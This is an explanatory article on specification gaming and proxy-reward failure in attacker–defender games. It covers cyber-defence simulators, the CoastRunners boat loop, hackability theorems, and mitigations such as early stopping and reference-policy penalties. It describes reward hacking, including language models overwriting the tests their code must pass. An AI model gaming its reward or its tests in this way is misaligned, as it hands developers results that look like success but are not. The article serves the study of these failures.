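# Specification gaming and proxy reward failure in attacker–defender games

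## Attacker–defender games and the rewards that stand in for goals

An attacker–defender game is a contest in which one side tries to take, reach or damage something and the other side spends limited resources to prevent it. Examples include security patrols, the defence of computer networks, and many board games and video games. Researchers now often use learning programs to play one or both sides. These programs improve by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward, which is a stand-in for what its designer wants. If the reward is a poor stand-in, a program defending a network can collect a lot of it while an intruder takes over the network.

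### States, actions and rewards

In a simple attacker–defender game, several computers are connected in a line. An intruder breaks in at one end and tries at each step to spread to the next machine, while the defender can clean one machine per step. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, set up nearly this game in a simulator called Yawning Titan. Their networks had 2 to 50 machines, and each episode lasted 100 steps. The intruder followed a fixed script in which it attacked on 90% of steps and did nothing on the rest, and its attacks always succeeded. In the simplest version, the defender could either scan the network or restore a machine.

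The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the wiring of the network and which machines the intruder holds. An *action* is a move open to a player in that state. A *policy* (game theorists say strategy) is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers over the episode, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

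G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the reward is −1 for every machine the intruder controls at the end of a step, and the intruder controls one machine, then two, then one, then none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 1.8 − 0.81 − 0 = −3.61. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to raise its expected return. Choosing the discount factor therefore involves a judgement about how much later losses matter. At γ = 0.9, a machine lost fifty steps from now counts about half a per cent as much as a machine lost now, and the network's owner may or may not agree with that weighting.

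This set-up is a Markov decision process when there is one decision-maker and a Markov game when there are several. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the Markov game framework to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and general-sum if the rewards need not cancel. Network defence is not zero-sum if cleaning a machine also harms the defender, for example by making it unavailable to staff for an hour, because the intruder doesn't gain from that downtime.

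### Best responses and exploitability

How good a defender's policy is depends on who is attacking, and an even smaller game shows why. The game has two machines, A worth 3 and B worth 1. In each round the defender guards one machine and the attacker, who cannot see which, attacks one. If the attacker chooses the unguarded machine, it gains that machine's value and the defender loses the same amount. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing.

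A *best response* is the policy that does best against a given opponent's policy. If the defender always guards A, the attacker's best response is to attack B every time, for a gain of 1 per round. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. In this game, the defender's equilibrium policy is to guard A three-quarters of the time. An attack on A then gains 3 × ¼ = 0.75 on average and an attack on B gains 1 × ¾ = 0.75, so the attacker does equally well with either. The attacker's equilibrium policy is to attack A one-quarter of the time. A policy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does against a best-responding opponent than an equilibrium policy would.

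| Defender's policy | Average loss if A is the target | Average loss if B is the target | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Guard A three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium policy limits the defender's loss against any attacker, but it is not always the best reply. Against an attacker who always targets A, for example, a defender who always guards A loses nothing. *Student of Games* (2021) describes the limit on losses as perfect defence in two-player zero-sum games, and adds that this guarantee means less in other games, such as those with three or more players.

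In large games, nobody can compute exactly the most an attacker could win. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) puts the limit of feasibility at a form of two-player poker with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points. For larger games, researchers can train a second agent solely to beat the first and treat the amount of training it needs as a sign of the first agent's strength. Failure by the second agent is weaker evidence than an exact calculation, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

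### Intended objectives and proxy rewards

Designers have an *intended objective*, such as keeping intruders off the network, but they train the agent on a *proxy reward*, such as −1 per compromised machine per step. To compare the two, theorists write the intended objective as a second reward function, the "true reward", and evaluate the same policy under both. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 work by Goodhart.

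Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the specification is a reward, this is usually called "reward hacking". Proxy reward failure is broader and covers any divergence between the proxy and the intended objective, whether or not the agent exploits a loophole.

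In the network game, the reward can miss part of what its designers care about even when the agent isn't gaming it. The simulator works in discrete steps and computes the reward at the end of each one. Suppose the intruder holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender restores one before the step ends. The end-of-step count is two, so the third break-in doesn't show up in the reward or in what the agent observes, though on a real network it might last long enough for someone to copy a database. Bates and colleagues therefore give each step a "ground-truth score", separate from the training reward, equal to the larger of the mid-step and end-of-step counts, which is three here.

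A defender that learns badly, scores badly and loses the network is a different case. It fails on both the proxy and the intended objective, so the fault lies with the training.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in how bad the outcome must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the agent with a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the task under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. By that definition, a network defender that exploits a quirk in its reward is not hacking if it still protects the network better than the base policy did. Skalse and colleagues use a stricter test, based on whether a change in policy could ever raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

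People also use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes them. In the first, training reinforces a behaviour because the reward function scores it more highly than the developers wanted. In the second, a language model cheats on a task described to it in words, for example by overwriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. The second can happen without a faulty training reward, so catching a model cheating does not by itself show what went wrong in its training.

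### The CoastRunners boat race

A single-player task gives a clear example of the gap between proxy and objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

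The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

The learning algorithm worked, in that it raised the number it was given to raise. Krakovna and colleagues argue that for someone building algorithms, specification gaming is even a good sign, since the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. They add that a weaker algorithm might have missed such a solution and ended up closer to what the designers wanted. Better learning therefore makes a careless specification more dangerous, at least where the loophole is hard to find.

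They class the boat race as a case of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate events to speed up learning. The label fits a little loosely because, by OpenAI's account, the targets were part of the game's own scoring system, and there was no separate reward for finishing the race that they could have supplemented. The researchers' mistake was to assume that a score someone else had designed to entertain human players measured what they wanted.

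### The catalogue of cases

The boat race is one entry in a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, began in April 2018. Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others had already made their own collections, and Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered anecdotes from artificial evolution. Krakovna merged these into one spreadsheet with a description and a source for each entry, and opened a form through which anyone could submit more. The list started with 30 examples, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 by April 2020. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it in total by the time it held some 50 examples.

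The list includes a behaviour only if it meets the literal objective, fails the designer's intent, and is clearly a hack rather than just a poor or surprising solution. Its entries cover evolutionary algorithms and program-repair tools as well as reinforcement learning, and some come from contests between programs.

The collection is good evidence that specification gaming happens and takes many forms. Krakovna has found it useful for answering people who commonly respond to a single case by saying the designers could just have closed that loophole. That response is harder to defend when there are fifty loopholes, each obvious only in hindsight. The cases come from many projects over several decades, though, so they don't show that any one project faces fifty loopholes.

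The list is close to useless as evidence of how often specification gaming occurs, because nobody submits the training runs in which an agent learned the intended behaviour or failed in an uninteresting way. Part of the list's appeal is that the entries are fun to read, so they are unlikely to be a representative sample. Their quality is also uneven. Some rest on published experiments, and others on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner or a comment on a web forum. One entry, about a key that reappears in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, includes a warning that the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature of the game. Measuring rates, or finding out which rewards fail and under what conditions, requires controlled experiments.

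### What an opponent adds

In CoastRunners, only the agent being trained could exploit the researchers' mistake. An attacker–defender game has a second player, which changes the problem in two ways.

In a contest, the opponent is part of the specification. *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) describes how a game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem if one player's policy stays fixed while the other learns. The fixed player's behavior is then part of the learner's environment, just as the network's wiring is. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. In a contest, the specification then has three parts: the reward, the rules with their scorer, and the opponent. Designers can get any one of these wrong even when the other two are fine.

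In the game with two machines, the designers do not realise that A matters three times as much as B, so they set a reward that values each at 1. Under this proxy reward, the equilibrium strategy is to choose a machine by tossing a coin, and a defender that does so is flawless by that measure. Its true loss is 1.5 per round against an attacker who knows what A is worth.

The game's rules and scorer can be misleading even when the reward is right. Bates and colleagues note that real attackers do not wait for their turn, whereas simulators usually fix the order of moves. They trained defenders under three move orders, including a random one in which the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond.

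A defender's score also depends on the attacker it faces. A defender that trains against an attacker who always goes for A will learn to guard A every round, and its training record will show no losses, but an attacker who goes for B will win every time. The same concern applies to the experiments of Bates and colleagues. In CAGE 2, the second and more complex of their simulators, with 13 computers and 145 possible defensive actions, the intruder takes the shortest path to its target, using some prior knowledge of the network. The ground-truth score corrects the flaw in the count of compromised machines, but it still measures only how well the defender does against this particular intruder.

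The other change is that somebody may benefit from the error. Against an attacker who picks machines at random, the defender above with the wrong values loses 1 per round on average, while a defender with the right values loses 0.75. Against an attacker who looks for the gap, the defender with the wrong values loses 1.5. The same mistake in the reward therefore adds 0.75 to the loss instead of 0.25, because the attacker has a reason to steer play towards it. *Less is more?* (2025), an earlier study of rewards in network defence, warns that weaknesses in a policy may go unnoticed until an adversary exploits them. An adversary may also tamper with what the defender learns from.

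An opponent also makes it harder to say what counts as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues contrast gaming with Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol, and was widely considered ingenious. They place such solutions on a spectrum with undesirable ones and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. In a contest, the aim is to find the other side's weaknesses, so a defender that exploits a predictable intruder is playing well. But if the intruder is a scripted stand-in for a real one, the defender may have learned only the script's patterns.

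The room for error in a reward varies with the game. Chess has a final result, so designers who want an agent to win can reward it for winning. Network defence, as Bates and colleagues observe, never reaches a state in which the defender has won. An intruder can always come back. Designers therefore have to invent a running score and decide how much each machine, minute and repair is worth.

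## When a higher proxy score means a worse result

In most contests nobody knows the best move, so it is hard to tell whether an agent's reward is misleading or the agent is playing badly for some other reason. But in the Erdős–Selfridge–Spencer game, an attacker–defender game, a short sum gives the defender's best move in every position, so anyone can check a proxy reward against perfect play.

### A game with a known best move

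The board has levels 0 to K, and the attacker starts with pieces spread over them. Each turn, the attacker divides its remaining pieces into two sets, A and B. The defender chooses one set to destroy, and every piece in the other set climbs one level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level K, and the defender wins if it destroys every piece first. Joel Spencer analysed this game, also called the tenure game, in 1994, building on work that Paul Erdős and John Selfridge published in 1973.

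To judge a position, imagine a defender that chooses by tossing a coin. A piece at level i must survive K − i tosses to reach the top, which happens with probability 2^−(K−i). Adding up these probabilities gives the *potential* of the position:

φ = Σ nᵢ · 2^−(K−i)

where nᵢ is the number of pieces at level i. A piece one step from the top counts 1/2, a piece two steps away counts 1/4, and so on, so a piece doubles in value whenever it climbs. The defender can force a win exactly when the potential at the start is below 1.

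If the potential is below 1 and the defender always destroys the set with the higher potential, the surviving set holds at most half the total, which is less than 1/2. Its potential doubles when its pieces climb, but stays below 1. A piece at level K would count 1 by itself, so no piece ever gets there. Since the survivors climb every turn, the game must end within K turns with no pieces left.

Now suppose the potential is at least 1 and no piece has reached the top yet. The attacker fills set A one piece at a time, working from the highest level down, and stops when A holds exactly 1/2. It can't overshoot. If the next piece is worth 1/8, for example, every piece already in A is worth 1/8 or 1/4, so A holds a whole number of eighths and is at least one eighth short of 1/2. Everything else goes into B, which then also holds at least 1/2. Whichever set the defender destroys, the other doubles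 to at least 1. The attacker therefore never runs out of pieces, and one eventually reaches the top. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018) introduced this way of splitting in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* because they wanted an attacker simple enough for a program to learn.

If set A is a single piece at level K−1, worth 1/2, and set B is three pieces at level K−3, worth 3/8 together, the total is 7/8 and the defender can win. But if its designers give it one point for each piece it destroys, and it chooses the larger immediate reward, it destroys B for three points. The piece in A then climbs to level K, and the defender loses.

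A defender that follows the potential destroys A instead and scores one point. The three pieces in B climb to level K−2, where they are worth 3/4 together. If the attacker splits them into a pair and a single piece, the defender destroys the pair, and the last piece climbs to level K−1. The attacker can only offer that piece against an empty set, so the defender destroys it and wins. If the attacker keeps all three together, the defender destroys them all.

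Over a whole game, the winning defender scores four points and the losing one scores three, so the undiscounted piece count ranks the two outcomes correctly. Discounting can reverse that ranking. With a discount factor of γ, the losing line has a return of 3, while the winning line has a return of 1 + 2γ + γ² if the attacker splits off a single piece. The winning return exceeds 3 only when γ is above about 0.73, so at γ = 0.7 the defender would get a higher return by losing at once.

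### Correct moves and lost games

Raghu and colleagues' experiments can be used to check a more reasonable proxy, the share of a defender's moves that match perfect play. They trained one defender by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning or losing, and recorded every position it saw. They then trained a second network with the same architecture by supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. The examples were the recorded positions, each labelled with the correct move.

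As expected, the supervised network chose the correct move more often. But the reinforcement learner played the game better in every comparison, and its lead grew with the number of levels.

The two networks differed in which moves they got wrong. If A is one piece at level K−2 and B is one piece at level K−3, the correct move is to destroy A. Destroying B does no harm, though, because A then rises to a value of only 1/2 and the defender can still win. In the earlier position, destroying B raised the potential from 7/8 to 1, which Raghu and colleagues call a fatal mistake, meaning one that turns a winnable position into a lost one. The reinforcement learner made more mistakes overall but far fewer fatal ones, especially in games with many levels.

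A defender can make a higher share of correct moves than another and still win fewer games. Suppose each game lasts ten moves. A defender that is right 95% of the time, but whose every error is fatal, wins about 60% of games. A defender that is right only 80% of the time, but whose errors are all harmless, wins every game. Supervised training counts harmless and decisive errors equally, whereas a reward for winning depends only on the result.

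Some of the supervised network's fatal mistakes might come from unfamiliar positions rather than from the way its training weighted errors. It learned from positions that the other defender had reached, and its own moves could lead to ones it had not seen. Either way, its score for correct moves was a poor guide to how well it would play.

A reward for winning is a faultless one here, but it can be hard to learn from. The perfect defender only has to compare two weighted sums, which the simplest kind of neural network can do. Even so, two of the three standard algorithms that Raghu and colleagues tried on such a network struggled in the harder settings, though deeper networks helped. More levels mean longer games, and so less feedback for each move. This is why designers are tempted to pay for something more frequent, such as captured pieces. (Paying for changes in a potential is a safer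 form of the same idea.)

### Hackable proxies

Piece counts and correct moves are two proxies in one game. Skalse and colleagues ask when any proxy is safe to optimise. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

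A proxy reward R₁ is hackable with respect to the true reward R₂ if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same score to policies that differ in true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no combination of rooms has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave things out of the proxy as long as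 their combined value doesn't exceed the value of any single thing that stays in.

The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with 90% probability each day and otherwise cleans nothing, while another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy (0.9 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.9 against 1).

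Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy gets the same return, or they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) So a nontrivial proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

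The proof is easiest to follow for agents that may choose a policy at random at the start of a game and keep it throughout. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both, since otherwise the rewards would conflict at the extremes. An agent can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, for any λ from 0 to 1. Any other policy π has the same return as one of these mixtures on R₁, say the one at λ = 0.4, and as one of them on R₂, say the one at λ = 0.6. The mixture at λ = 0.5 then beats π on R₁ but loses to it on R₂, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

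Agents that choose afresh at every step can't use that coin, so the proof for them uses geometry. A policy's *visit counts* are the discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's return. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward is a direction in which the return rises. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. A set of policies contains such a step if it has room to move in every direction around some point. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a similar picture using the slopes of the two returns.

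Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. But if there are only finitely many policies, for example because the agent never randomises, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from this second result, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer may not have found it.

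The same paper extends the argument from wrong rewards to wrong models of how the environment responds. Suppose policies rank differently under two such models and are not all equal under either. If agents may use any policy, including ones that change over time, some policy is better than another under the first model and worse than it under the second. In a contest, the opponent is part of the environment, so a simulated attacker that differs from the real one is a wrong model in this sense, and a correct reward does not fix it.

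A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, however, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts complicated behaviours that would do a lot of good but score badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, although training on the proxy is very unlikely to find them. *Correlated Proxies* also rejects this test as too restrictive. The theorem does show that safety can't come from the proxy alone and has to come from limits on which policies an agent can reach or how strongly training optimises the proxy.

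### One proxy, two attackers

Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment, so in a contest it depends on the attacker. The derivation below uses their definition but is not one of their results. It shows, for the position with sets A and B above, a proxy that is safe against one attacker and hackable against another. The proxy is one point per piece destroyed, without discounting, and the true reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

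Both attackers begin by offering A and B. If the defender takes B, it loses with three points. If it takes A, it has one point and faces three pieces at level K−2.

The splitting attacker then offers a pair against a single piece. If the defender destroys the pair, it has three points, and the attacker offers the last piece against an empty set. The defender then wins with four points if it destroys the piece, or loses with three if it destroys the empty set. If the defender instead destroys the single piece, it has two points and faces two pieces at level K−1. The attacker separates them, the defender destroys one, and the other reaches the top, so the defender loses with three points.

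The bunching attacker puts all three pieces in one set and leaves the other empty. A defender that destroys the pieces wins with four points. If it destroys the empty set, the three pieces move up to level K−1, and the attacker splits them into a pair and a single piece. The defender then loses with three or two points, depending on which set it destroys.

| Result | Points against the splitting attacker | Points against the bunching attacker |
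|---|---|---|
| Win | 4 | 4 |
| Loss | 3 | 2 or 3 |

Against the splitting attacker, the expected score is always 3 plus the probability of winning, so the proxy and the true reward are equivalent. Against the bunching attacker, choosing the defender with the higher average score can mean choosing the one that wins less often. A defender that takes B at the start scores 3 and never wins. Another defender takes A, destroys the three pieces with probability 0.4, and otherwise destroys the empty set and then the single piece. It wins 40% of its games, but its average score is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8.

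When Raghu and colleagues gave trained defenders a choice between destroying a single piece and destroying an empty set, the defenders sometimes chose the empty set, and did so more often as the number of levels rose. A perfect learner would avoid this particular mistake, because the highest score against either attacker comes from winning every game. The risk is for a learner that improves its score but stops short of the maximum.

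The choice of attacker also mattered in the experiments, which rewarded defenders for winning. Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against a perfect attacker and then tested them against one that splits its pieces unevenly. The defenders did noticeably worse against the uneven attacker, even though it is in theory the easier opponent. Defenders trained against a learning attacker did better against it.

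### How stronger optimisation can hurt

How capable the learner is partly determines whether training reaches the policies on which proxy and true reward conflict. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The true reward dropped as the networks grew under five of the proxies. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt and came with a new kind of behaviour, a change they call a phase transition.

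In one of the traffic tasks, the intended objective was short journeys and the proxy was a high average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, whereas larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it made the average journey much longer, because some of the stopped cars never arrived. Tests with only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this failure.

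Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, under a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. In most of the cases they tested, the two rewards were clearly positively correlated, but hacking still occurred.

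Under the other four proxies, including the one that was too lenient on jerky movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward. In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks typically flew better, passed more checkpoints and so earned more points. A flawed proxy can therefore be good enough if it rewards the skills that the true objective requires.

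Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the rise and fall of true reward on a larger scale, in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't measure how often rewards that people design would fail, but it does suggest that the pattern can occur without unusually bad luck.

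An invented example shows why a higher proxy score can mean a worse result. A defender has nine hours a week to divide between patrols and repairs. The proxy reward is 2 per patrol hour and 1 per repair hour, while the true reward is 1 per patrol hour and 2 per repair hour. Starting from zero hours of each, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two patrol hours for every repair hour, which also raises the true reward. Six hours of patrols and three of repairs use up the nine hours. After that, the defender can raise the proxy only by replacing repair hours with patrol hours, and each hour replaced adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 off the true reward.

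| Patrol hours | Repair hours | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

Visit counts are limited like these hours, since an agent that spends more time in one state has less for the others. Early in training there is slack, and optimising a proxy roughly aligned with the true reward improves both. Once that slack runs out, each further gain in the proxy requires a larger change in behaviour, and true reward becomes more likely to fall. The risk is smaller when the directions of the two rewards are closer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models. Early on, a higher proxy reward goes with better answers, but later the model drifts towards unusual outputs that score well mostly because of superficial features.

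### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, the obvious remedy is to stop in time. The designers can't watch the true reward as training proceeds, or they would hardly need a proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that uses only the proxy and an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treating both as directions in the space of visit counts. Training stops when

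(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction).

In the example with nine hours, the proxy's direction, (2, 1), has length √5, or about 2.24, and is about 37° from the true direction, (1, 2). If θ is set to that angle, the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or about 1.34. While the defender is adding hours, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. Once the defender starts swapping hours, the proxy gains only 0.71 per unit, so training stops at six hours of patrols and three of the other activity, where the true reward is 12. If the designers believed the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.58, and training would continue to nine hours of patrols, where the true reward is 9.

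The cautious rule also loses reward when the proxy is better than feared. Suppose the true objective counted only patrols, at 1 per hour. That direction is about 27° from the proxy, well within the 37° limit, but the rule would still stop at six hours of patrols when nine were available. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule always prevented a fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

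I would not expect many designers to know θ.

If the real angle is larger than the chosen limit, the result can be as bad as that of unrestrained training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind a learned one. In a contest the angle also depends on the opponent, so an estimate made against one attacker may not hold against another. For piece counts in the Erdős–Selfridge–Spencer position, the angle is zero against the splitting attacker, because the two rewards are equivalent in that case, and greater than zero against the bunching attacker.

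### Staying close to a reference policy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation power among the ways to reduce the risks of a wrong objective. Early stopping is one such limit. Another is to let training run but penalise the agent for straying from a policy that designers already have reason to trust. *Correlated Proxies* supplies a guarantee for this approach, using its base policy as the reference:

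(true gain) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy. The correlation between proxy and true reward under that policy is r, and σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the agent's distribution of states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is zero if the two are the same and grows quickly if the agent often does things the base policy rarely did.

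Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy has a positive lower limit. Calculating the limit also requires r, which designers can estimate only if someone has judged the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

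Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. *Correlated Proxies* argues for comparing state visits instead, because small changes in action can add up. In the insulin simulator, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a network defender that skips one repair could leave an intruder in control of a server for the rest of the episode.

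The experiments in three of the simulators support the argument. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) for the more successful version of each penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
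| Proxy, penalty on visits | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on visits clearly improved on the base policy in all three tasks. In the epidemic task, it still achieved less than half of the possible improvement. These results are somewhat optimistic because each method's penalty strength was chosen using the true reward, which designers would not normally have. The penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess should do less harm.

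The usual penalty on actions uses a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is weaker against rare extremes. If an agent raises the probability of some odd outcome from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, while χ² is about 1. If the proxy mistakenly gives that outcome a reward of 100,000, the agent's average reward rises by about 100 for a tiny penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors, the penalty can work well. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the problem is more of a concern for future rewards than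 for those models.

Pan and colleagues built detectors that flag an agent when its actions differ too much from those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%, although different detectors failed on different tasks.

All these comparisons with a reference policy are also weaker in a contest, because the positions the reference policy visits depend on which attackers it played. A new attacker can lead the defender into positions where nobody has measured how well the proxy works, and a penalty on the defender's behaviour does not limit what the attacker does.

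*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines a related problem in network defence, where a small error in estimating the attacker's values can change its whole response. The setting is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a set-up first and the attacker then responds. The defender places decoys to change what the attacker finds rewarding. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker values a database at 10, and makes a decoy look worth exactly 10, hoping the attacker will choose it. If the attacker really values the database at 10.1, every attack goes to the database. Wu and colleagues recommend set-ups that leave a margin, such as a decoy that looks worth 11, and prove that a robust solution exists whenever the defender can reach its best payoff without spending its whole budget.

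## Rewards for intermediate gains

As in the Erdős–Selfridge–Spencer game, a reward for winning gives a learner little feedback on each move. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives the example of a soccer game in which a player receives credit or punishment only after a goal. The player may have made hundreds of moves by then, and working out which of them helped is called the credit assignment problem. An agent gets a *sparse* reward like this one only in a few defining situations, while a *dense* reward gives feedback for many states and actions at every step.

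Designers therefore often reward agents for kills, territory or resources, which usually come before a win. With this kind of reward shaping, an agent can keep collecting these rewards without ever winning. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a robot soccer player is rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring, and the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for goals. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress on the way. The agent learned to ride in a loop and keep collecting the reward.

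### Paying for evictions

Suppose a defender protects one machine, and an intruder enters whenever the defender lets it. The designers want the machine to stay clean, so the true reward is −1 for every step that ends with the intruder inside. But they train the defender on a proxy that gives 1 for each eviction and nothing for an intrusion. Over 100 steps, a defender that alternates between letting the intruder in and evicting it gets a proxy reward of 50, while one that always keeps the intruder out gets 0 because it has nobody to evict.

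| Defender's policy | True reward | Reward for evictions | Total change in −(compromised machines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the intruder out | 0 | 50 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Let it in and evict it, 50 times | −50 | 50 | 0 |
| Let it in and leave it there | −100 | 0 | −1 |

Adding the eviction bonus to the true reward, instead of replacing the true reward with it, helps only if the bonus is small. Each cycle of intrusion and eviction earns the defender the bonus but loses 1 from the true reward. At a bonus of 0.5 the defender does best to keep the intruder out, at 1 it is indifferent, and at 1.5 it earns 25 by letting the intruder in 50 times. The safe size also depends on details that designers may overlook, such as when losses are counted. If they are counted at the end of each step and the defender can clean the machine before then, no loss is recorded, and any positive bonus rewards the defender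 for letting the intruder in.

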